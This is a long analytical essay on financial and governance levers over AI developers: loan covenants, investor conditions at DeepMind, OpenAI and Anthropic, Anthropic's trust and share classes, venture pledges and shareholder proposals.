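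The comparison exaggerates the cost of a training pause, because the chips wouldn't be idle. Even so, a small rate rise is much better suited to enforcing the reporting duty than a duty to delay. Writing a report takes a few people a few days, so $87.5 million is more than enough to make a developer do it on time, unless reputational damage from the news would cost it more.

Refusing a payout is a stronger remedy. The sixteen payouts total $34.5 billion, or about $2.2 billion each on average. The developer owes no rent on chips that never arrive, so it would lose only the profit it could have made with them, but that would probably be a lot for a company short of computing power. Broadcom would also lose a sale until the safeguard was in place. It might press the developer to fix the problem or the lenders to waive the condition, so the contract should not give Broadcom a vote on the waiver.

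The lenders will lose this sanction when they make the last payout, after a little more than a year, with about four years of the loan still to run. After that they could only raise the interest rate or declare a default, which they would be unlikely to do over a missing safeguard. But Anthropic will probably need more chips before the loan ends, and lenders on the next deal could refuse to sign until it had kept its promises on the last one. This would work best if the same few lenders kept returning, as Blackstone has so far.

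### Who would decide that the developer had broken its promise

A bank's credit officers can check whether a developer's safety framework is still on its website, but they can't tell whether a filter meant to block help with biological weapons works. The lenders and developer could name an outside assessor before signing the loan, much as banks that follow the Equator Principles use independent consultants to review dams. The assessor should check something narrow, such as whether a listed safeguard is running and passes an agreed test. The assessor's certificate is less useful if the framework itself is weak, as some are.

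Access may be easier to get than it looks. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as accepting evaluators working inside the company, who could supply the evidence. The developer shouldn't be able to dismiss the assessor on its own. If the two sides disagree, a second expert could decide within ten days while the lenders withhold the payout.

Lenders can also waive a breach, and in many shared loans the holders of more than half the debt decide whether to do so. In the June deal, the senior lenders hold 87% of the debt. If votes were proportional to debt held, the senior lenders, who have the least to lose, could always outvote the junior lenders. A safety covenant would need a separate vote for the junior debt, or a rule that the money can be released only with the assessor's certificate.

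The October deal would make votes even harder to organise. The banks plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt as investment-grade bonds once the chips arrive, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, and thousands of bondholders can't sensibly debate a missing safeguard. The developer also couldn't send them all a confidential incident report, because a listed company can't privately give some investors news that would move its share price. The reports would have to go to the assessor and a few lenders who agreed not to trade on them, or be public from the start.

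## Share terms at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The lenders behind Anthropic's chips don't seem to have asked for any safety terms. The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic gives little support for the idea that shareholders are better placed to ask. At DeepMind and Anthropic the founders proposed the safety terms, and at OpenAI two state attorneys general pressed for them. The investors who set conditions mostly wanted the usual investor terms.

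### DeepMind's conditions for its buyer

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. At the founders' request, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and, as the founders later explained, to keep it away from military uses. The founders could ask for these terms because Facebook was also interested and because Google mainly wanted the researchers, who could have gone elsewhere.

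The ethics board had very little publicly visible effect. Google never published the members' names, and press accounts suggest they barely met. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

The ban on military work has also weakened. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. About 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder who now runs Google's AI research, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international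 law, but it no longer rules out specific applications.

The contract is private, so outsiders don't know whether the 2014 condition is still binding. The founders would struggle to enforce it anyway, because they had sold their shares and could only threaten to resign when Google changed its mind. Google could have held back part of the price for five years, until an outside reviewer confirmed that it had kept its promises. The founders could also have kept a golden share, a single share with a veto over listed decisions. Anthropic later built its governance around a similar device.

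### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The company's duty to its mission took priority over profit. A commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* noted that OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Another participant doubted that such a disclaimer would have much legal effect without matching provisions in the corporate structure. OpenAI did have some such provisions, as its investors could not elect or dismiss the nonprofit's board.

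A cap changes an investor's incentives most in extreme cases. Suppose someone invests $10 million with a 95% chance of losing everything, a 4% chance of making 50 times the investment and a 1% chance of making 1,000 times.

- Without a cap, the expected payout is 0.04 × $500 million + 0.01 × $10 billion = $120 million.
- With a cap of 100 times, it is 0.04 × $500 million + 0.01 × $1 billion = $30 million.

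The cap removes three quarters of the expected payout, all of it from the outcome in which the company becomes enormously powerful. An investor with a capped stake therefore has less reason to push for a gamble that might produce that outcome. But it still has a strong reason to want a success worth 50 times its money, so the cap doesn't discourage rushing for ordinary commercial reasons.

The structure failed its first serious test. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the investors. The investors had no vote, but several pressed for his return, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. The board had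 the legal power to overrule the investors, but it could not run the company without its staff.

### What OpenAI's later investors wanted

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a deal that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a more conventional for-profit structure within two years. Investors also wanted the profit cap removed. Both changes would have made OpenAI more like an ordinary company, in which investors own a proportional share of its profits.

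OpenAI set a condition of its own, asking the new investors not to fund five rivals, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid competitors, sources say*. Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had started that year, develop large models. The other two, Perplexity and Glean, sell search products. Venture investors usually avoid backing direct competitors anyway, but Reuters reported that giving them a list of companies to avoid was unusual.

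The request was not legally binding, did not cover existing investments, and doesn't seem to have lasted. Microsoft and Nvidia both took part in the 2024 round. Two years later they joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Still, the episode suggests an unusual safety condition, in which a developer that investors are eager to fund could ask them not to back any company without a published safety framework. The developer would have a commercial reason to do this, since it would make fundraising harder for less careful rivals. It would also have a reason to define "careful" in its own favor, and competition lawyers would probably object.

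In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a much larger round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year.

### What the attorneys general wanted

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control over the company. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and did most of its work in California, so the attorneys general of both states were responsible for protecting its charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, with conditions, on 28 October 2025.

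OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, required the directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings as an observer. California's conditions included measures to protect teenagers.

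| Who set the condition | What OpenAI had to do | What it risked |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in the 2024 round | Convert to a conventional for-profit structure within two years | Investors could ask for their money back |
| SoftBank, 2025 | Complete the restructuring by 31 December 2025 | Up to $20 billion of planned investment |
| Delaware and California attorneys general, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control and let its safety committee halt releases | The officials could oppose the restructuring in court |

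The investors got most of what they wanted, including ordinary shares without a cap. They probably also strengthened the officials' position without meaning to. With SoftBank's deadline two months away, OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if the attorneys general refused or delayed, so accepting a strong safety committee was a small concession by comparison. A public body that wants safety terms could look for moments like this, when a developer urgently needs its consent for some other reason.

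The terms are clear about who decides, but the committee has no stated test for when to stop a release, and it doesn't seem to have publicly blocked one. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It has more money for charity if the share price rises, which gives it a reason to dislike costly delays. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, though the agreement required it to have at least two who did not within a year.

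Officials could not impose conditions of this kind on most developers. Jennings and Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, had that power only because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic was a company from the beginning, so no official had charitable assets to protect.

### Anthropic's early investors

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They said they left to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Their first investors included people who shared that concern. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which received non-voting shares.

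FTX's stake in Anthropic carried no votes, so no one gained a formal say over the company when the stake changed hands. After FTX collapsed in 2022, the stake passed to its bankruptcy administrators, who sold it in 2024 to raise cash for creditors. Anthropic reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy the shares, for reasons of national security. But a developer can drop its own limits on who invests when it needs money. In a leaked 2025 message to staff, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although this would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

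The largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, also hold shares without ordinary voting rights. The few publicly known conditions on their investments are commercial. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The revenue condition could work against safety. If Anthropic withdrew a model for several months and missed a target, it might lose some of Google's funding as well as revenue from customers.

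These investors also have influence beyond their votes. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to press figures quoted by thezvi. Because Anthropic needs this computing, both companies could get a hearing without any votes, much as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. They would probably be poor advocates of a pause, though, because they want to sell more computing.

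### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to counter investor pressure. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. In the original design, the trust's powers would grow over time until it could elect a majority of the board.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend the trust under its 2023 design. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors before the trust gained its majority. A supermajority of stockholders (a margin well above half) could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's advisers described this last route as a failsafe against bad decisions by the trustees.

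*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this might leave the trust with little power, since the investors it was supposed to resist could vote it away. The objection is fair in principle, but its strength depends on how large the supermajority had to be and which shares counted. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring. It interpreted the company's charter as protecting the trust's special share for as long as the trust chose to keep it. The charter also required Anthropic to give the trust five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares with at least half of the votes. The writer would have preferred a threshold of 2%, because an investor can gain much influence long before owning half of a company.

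### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The first page of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". The company has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
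| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust doesn't elect | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few listed matters | No |

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (The Information) reported before the filing that the founders had never had extra votes, and that supervoting power was meant to protect them from outside shareholders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold about 1.7 billion, or roughly 13% of the 13.3 billion shares implied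 by the company's value at listing. The founders keep their extra votes even if they own very little, so if they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2.5% of the company and still control 50.1% of the ordinary votes. If most of them can't agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

The trust has a weak majority on the seven-member board. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, explains that the trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The committee doesn't have to be independent because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as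 a "controlled company", and one of its members is Daniela Amodei, the president and the chief executive's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Suppose the board has to decide whether to hold back a profitable model for three months of extra testing. The trust's three directors want the delay and the founders' three do not. The seventh director, whom both sides had to approve, decides. If the vote goes against the trust, it can replace its own three directors, who already agreed with it, but it can't replace the seventh alone. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that trustees cannot determine directors' everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly either.

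Lichtenberg lists four trustees and one empty seat. The four are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is mainly known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic intends the trust to include that expertise. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, and it means the trustees depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

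The trust's powers have no end date, but others can still amend them. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most will have the most influence. These employees may take safety more seriously than the average shareholder. But because they work for the founders, they are an awkward check on them.

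The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times. The Standard explains that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would have to win elections over several years. The trust would then have the strongest position on the board, but the decisions that matter most for safety would probably have been made long before.

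### What the filing tells buyers

Anthropic is unusually open that it may put its mission ahead of its share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, quotes a warning that the company's governance could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, even when this hurts near-term shareholder value.

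A warning like this works a little like a condition that the seller sets for the buyer. Shareholders who bought after reading it will find it hard to claim that a safety delay surprised them, so the directors can delay with less fear of a lawsuit, though the warning doesn't oblige them to do so.

Other parts of the filing give buyers less reason to expect costly caution from Anthropic. thezvi reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and as presenting slower development as something the whole industry must do together. Anthropic also plans to compete by using its own models to build better ones. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company admits new models could develop so quickly that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. Yet about five weeks after the filing, Amodei announced the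 training delay of at least six weeks, when rivals had made no matching promise. The filing seems to have understated what Anthropic would do alone, at least for a delay of that length.

Buyers do have one legal tool under Delaware law. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that takes about 24,100 shares, which even a small foundation could afford. People harmed by the company's products can't sue under this provision unless they own shares. The suits are difficult to win, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some sensible person would approve it. The main use of a lawsuit may be to bring internal safety records to light.

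Ordinary voting offers much less. Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, according to the filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a critical column, objects that the public has to take on faith that the founders will do the right thing. Investors seemed willing to do so. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some might discount the shares because of the public purpose. Anthropic set its price above the expected range of $70 to $78 and raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. Nobody can know what they would have fetched with ordinary votes, but a discount large enough to discourage other developers from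 copying the structure seems unlikely.

This structure lets founders delay or rush a release without fearing a shareholder revolt. It replaces the judgement of a large, mostly profit-minded group with that of seven people, so its value for safety depends on who they are.

### Investors and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's investors faced a conflict between safety terms and revenue in 2026. In February the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons from its terms of use. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

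Press reports in March described some investors urging Amodei to calm the dispute and using their own contacts in the administration to help. The reports relied on unnamed sources, so it's hard to judge how strong the pressure was. The investors seem to have worried mainly about lost business and Amodei's combative tone, and don't seem to have publicly demanded that the company drop the two limits. Anthropic kept both limits while it fought the case. In October, it still treated the Pentagon as a risk to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

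The dispute is a modest success for Anthropic's governance, since the company endured a serious commercial threat to keep an end-use restriction. It is weaker evidence on whether the trust or the non-voting shares made the difference. Amodei might have refused under any structure, and giving in would also have hurt the company, because many of the staff cared about those limits and rivals were eager to hire them.

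### Do safety-minded investors change anything?

Tallinn has defended investing in AI developers in public exchanges with critics, describing the policy roughly as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He added that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, have followed similar policies.

Tallinn defended the safety-minded investment in Anthropic by arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capital funds would probably have backed the company from the start, perhaps even at a better price. On this view, the safety-minded money mainly changed who the first shareholders were. Tallinn believed that the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. Berk and van Binsbergen's research on traded shares supports the general point that other investors usually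 step in when one refuses to fund a profitable company.

One critic accepted much of this and agreed that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway, although its first round came before ChatGPT made AI fashionable. But the critic argued that these investors' support also signalled to talented engineers that people worried about AI risk approved of the company, which may have made recruiting easier. Tallinn conceded that this was plausible. The AI researcher Wei Dai had declined to invest partly to avoid signalling approval, and Tallinn said the same concern had caused hesitation before the investment.

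The critic also thought the safety community should have acted together, since Anthropic would have lost much of its early support if donors, researchers and advisers had all refused to help start another frontier developer. Tallinn acknowledged that this is a fair criticism under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. One investor's refusal changes almost nothing, but refusal by every like-minded investor might matter. The effect would have depended on how many investors and engineers joined. Green and Vallee's study of coal suggests that refusal works only if the group supplies much of an industry's money. Safety-minded investors in 2021 probably controlled only a small share of available venture capital, though like-minded engineers may have made up a larger share of the talent.

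Tallinn also argues that the investment pays out when the money is most useful. The shares do well if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is more urgent and needs more money, and badly if it advances slowly. Suppose a $10 million stake becomes $1 billion in the fast case and $2 million in the slow one, while an ordinary index fund would become $20 million in both. In the fast case, the AI stake provides fifty times as much money as the index fund. This works as a hedge only if the investment doesn't make the fast case much more likely, so the argument depends on the earlier claim that others would have supplied the money.

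The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. The critic asked whether the work these grants fund makes up for the extra competition that a new developer creates. Tallinn did not claim to know, and complained that it is hard to act when even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

An investor can also lose the freedom to criticise, because it is awkward to attack a company in public after endorsing it with an investment. The critic proposed that investors publish their concerns before they invest, so that job applicants and journalists would know what to watch for. Tallinn replied that concerns about a start-up doing net harm are extremely rare among investors outside AI, and agreed that it is a mistake to expect only good side effects from AI. Publishing concerns would take an investor almost no effort,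 but a founder with many offers might prefer an investor who kept quiet.

Neither side pointed to a safety term that the early investors had obtained in return for their money. Such a term might have been easier to ask for in 2021 than now, because Anthropic was then a new company with no product. A right to see dangerous-capability results, or a promise not to weaken a safety policy without notice, would have been a small concession. Instead the investors relied on the founders, who later designed Anthropic's trust themselves.

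The listing will make the early stakes easy to sell. Tallinn had said that a lack of cash limited the grants. According to The Tech Portal, most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% must wait up to a year. Some shares can be sold earlier. Much of the money for safety work should therefore arrive from mid-2027 onward. The groups that receive it will have a reason to be lenient with Anthropic, at least while their donors still hold its shares.

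## Venture capital pledges and shareholder votes

Anthropic's early backers relied on trust in its founders. Other venture investors have since made written pledges that are not part of any contract. Shareholders in listed technology companies have gone a little further by holding votes, which outsiders can count but the companies can ignore.

### The venture firms' commitments

On 14 November 2023, 35 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments on AI organised by Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives. Its founders were Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst and two former executives of the payments company Stripe, according to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023). The US Commerce Secretary joined the launch, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible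 AI for startups* (2023). *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*, a later note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, put the number of signatories above 100, counting both venture funds and others in the technology industry.

PYMNTS (2023) lists five parts of the commitments: a general commitment to responsible AI, including internal governance; "appropriate transparency and documentation"; forecasts of risks and benefits; auditing and testing; and "feedback cycles and ongoing improvements". A longer protocol suggests how to carry them out. According to Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, its suggestions include regular meetings of staff from every part of the company, limits on uses beyond the stated purpose, and a model card for each new version of a model (a short document on how the company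 uses the model and what safety evaluations it ran). A start-up could do all of this and still release a dangerous product, because none of the five parts sets a result that a test must reach. The model card is almost the only item an outsider could easily look up.

The venture firms themselves promised less than this. They committed to encourage the companies they own stakes in to adopt the protocol, and to consider it in due diligence, the checks they make before investing. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* reports that the commitments aren't binding and that the firms and start-ups must enforce them themselves.

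A signatory therefore does not have to act if a portfolio company ignores the commitments. Suppose a firm owns 15% of a start-up that sells software for ranking job applicants, and the founders refuse to test the software for bias. The firm recommended the protocol and considered the founders' attitude before it invested, so it has kept its pledge. The pledge allows it to raise the matter at board meetings, stay out of the next funding round or drop the subject.

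Gaurab Bansal, the coalition's executive director, hoped that founders would check whether investors kept their promises, and that investors would do the same for founders. But a founder who dislikes testing has no reason to complain about an investor who doesn't insist on it.

The organisers originally had a firmer protocol in mind. Their 2023 plan, Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, described it as an "accountability mechanism" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort. By September, Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) described it as "less about forcing mechanisms" than about company culture. It noted that a venture firm seldom controls a company, although several firms together can hold a majority. This limited control is a fair reason not to promise outcomes, but it doesn't explain why the firms left out steps they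 do control, such as refusing to invest until they have seen a start-up's test results.

### The objections

Some founders thought even this pledge went too far. PYMNTS reports that some people in AI cancelled meetings with signatories because they thought the pledge endangered open-source research and contributed to regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. One chief executive thanked the organisers for providing a list of investors to turn down.

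Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.AI, objected to the promise to audit and test products to "ensure" their safety, arguing that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying would probably reduce safety. He is right that nobody can ensure it, since people can use such a model for purposes its maker never tested. A promise to test for named dangers and publish the results would avoid this problem. Whether trying would reduce safety depends on what a company does. Keeping a model's weights secret may concentrate power in a few companies, but testing the model before release does not.

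It is less clear how the pledge itself could hurt start-ups, because it is not binding. The underlying dispute was probably about regulation. Axios reported that the organisers also hoped to prevent rules imposed from above, while their critics expected the pledge to encourage them. Taneja replied to the critics by stressing the value of open source and the difference between a company's internal governance and regulation.

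Other critics said that venture investors were not equipped to audit AI models. Later evidence supports them.

### Evidence of use

Lowenstein Sandler expected signatories to look for detailed testing protocols, evidence of governance structures, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many did. The resources page of Responsible Innovation Labs lists guides up to June 2025, but no report on how signatories applied the commitments.

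Radical Ventures, a Canadian fund that invests only in AI, is the clearest example of a signatory doing what it pledged. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, describes the risk register that the fund uses in due diligence and has made public. Radical scores each threat by likelihood and severity, under the headings of social and ethical impact, legal compliance and technical risk. The scores guide the investment committee's discussion but don't decide the outcome. The fund seems to have published the register at about the time the pledge was launched, so the register is weak evidence that signing changed anything.

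ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* (2026) reports on a survey of 56 venture investors, which was not limited to signatories. Nearly three quarters expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially. Yet only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as "good", and 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. One of the survey's organisers, Reframe Venture, offers tools and training for assessing AI risks, so it benefits from showing a gap, but the investors had little reason to understate their own abilities.

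About half of those surveyed expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. Those discussions may matter more than the pledge, because they could lead to contracts that hold a firm to it. Venture firms invest money from limited partners, such as pension funds and foundations, under contracts. A limited partner could use its contract to require the firm to collect test results from every AI company it backs and report each year on those that refused.

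A second pledge comes a little closer to contract terms. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* lists 21 signatories, many of them investors specialising in cybersecurity and defence, and mainly aims to keep technology from America's adversaries. It applies to new investments led by a signatory, and the lead investor normally negotiates the terms. The signatories say they will ensure that companies test their AI models robustly and identify "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities", and that they may write these commitments into the deal documents or pursue them through the board. But they promise only their "best efforts", and any contract terms should let the company choose its own method. A developer could therefore meet the testing requirement with tests it had designed to be easy to pass.

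### Shareholder proposals on AI

Small shareholders in listed American companies can put proposals to a shareholder vote. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, anyone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one, can submit a short text. The company must normally include it in the voting papers it sends to shareholders. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote.

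| Company and meeting | What the filers asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it has adopted | 37.5% |
| Alphabet and Meta, 2024 | A yearly report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI | 16% to 18% at each |
| Amazon, 2024 | A new board committee on the risks of AI | About 10% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its checks against human rights abuses by customers work | Over 26% |
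| Microsoft, 2025 | A human rights assessment of data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia | Over 27% |
| Microsoft, 8 December 2026 | Much the same report on customers, covering AI and cloud services | Not yet known |

The Microsoft figures come from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting this year's proposal. A Catholic religious order and 55 other shareholders filed the proposal, and together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares. Last year's filers owned only $80 million of shares in a company worth trillions. They were still able to win more than a quarter of the vote because Microsoft had to send their text to every shareholder.

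The filers are right to ask whether Microsoft's checks work. They say that an Israeli intelligence unit stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's first review failed to find this, and its second did so only after journalists had reported it. A shareholder could ask the same question about an AI developer's safety framework.

The filers might not get an answer even if they win the vote, because Microsoft would write the report itself. In June it published a summary of the second review, and the filers criticise that summary for leaving out the method and the specific findings. Another report with as little detail would technically meet their request.

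Microsoft's board opposes all four of this year's shareholder proposals, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). The other three concern climate disclosure, data operations in conflict regions and separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive. None of the four, or of the earlier proposals in the table, asks for dangerous-capability test results.

### How founders' votes cap the result

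Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of those at Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. If founders vote against a proposal, the result is

*result* = *s* × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the founders' share of the votes and *s* is the level of support among everyone else. At Meta, unanimous support from the other shareholders would produce a result of only 40%. A result of 17% there means that about 42% of the other votes were in favour, which is more than Apple's proposal received. The published percentages therefore can't be compared across companies without this correction. (Founders' real weight is usually a little higher, because some other shareholders don't vote.)

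Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces, gives its founders similar protection. Investor Advocates for Social Justice quotes one of the Microsoft filers as saying that 56% of Palantir's non-insider investors backed a human rights impact assessment. If insiders held half the votes and opposed it, the official result would have been about 28% in favor. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders opposed could get at most 49.9% of the vote.

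The corrected figure still has some use. Even a board that has no need to fear losing the vote may publish a report to avoid a yearly argument if it knows most outside investors want one.

### The SEC's plan to end the rule

Even this limited right may soon disappear. In 2025 the SEC changed its guidance to make it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals for "micromanaging" the business. Minerva Analytics' *Eliminating Environmental and Social* (2025) reports a surge in companies' requests to do so. That November, the SEC's staff also stopped giving a view on most such requests for the 2026 season, leaving companies to decide for themselves and shareholders to sue if they disagreed.

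Under the guidance, safety proposals that are specific enough to check are easier to exclude as micromanagement. For example, anyone could check whether Alphabet had published its cyberattack test results within 30 days of each release, but a proposal requesting this would be easier to exclude than one requesting a general report on AI risk. Alphabet could satisfy the general request with almost any report.

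On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has inhibited the development of state law. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether the company had to include a shareholder's proposal in its voting papers. Where neither gave shareholders that right, they would generally have to send out their own voting papers, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. Few religious orders would pay to do this for an advisory vote at Microsoft, which has millions of shareholders.

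According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), the new rules would also let a company leave a shareholder proposal off its voting card, describe it briefly in its papers and cast the votes entrusted to it on returned cards against the proposal, unless shareholders ticked a box to prevent this. The SEC (2026) also proposes to end the filing of notices of exempt solicitation, the type of document in which Investor Advocates for Social Justice made its case on Microsoft.

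None of this is final, and companies can keep the old arrangement voluntarily. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to apply the existing thresholds for one more year, at the request of the conservative activist Paul Chesser. Investors who bought shares at Anthropic's November listing must hold them for at least a year before they can use Rule 14a-8, which may no longer exist by then.

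### Investor guides and a new network

Large investors can also press companies in private, and several groups have published guidance on what to ask. The International Corporate Governance Network, whose leading members manage about $77 trillion, has an engagement guide on AI. Nevalainen's *Responsible AI* summarises its expectations as board oversight, responsible AI practices, risk management, transparency and explainability, and compliance with regulation. The first four overlap heavily with Norges Bank's expectations, and the fifth adds only that companies should obey the law. The list is a reasonable agenda for a first meeting but, like Norges Bank's, it sets no threshold for when a company has failed to meet it.

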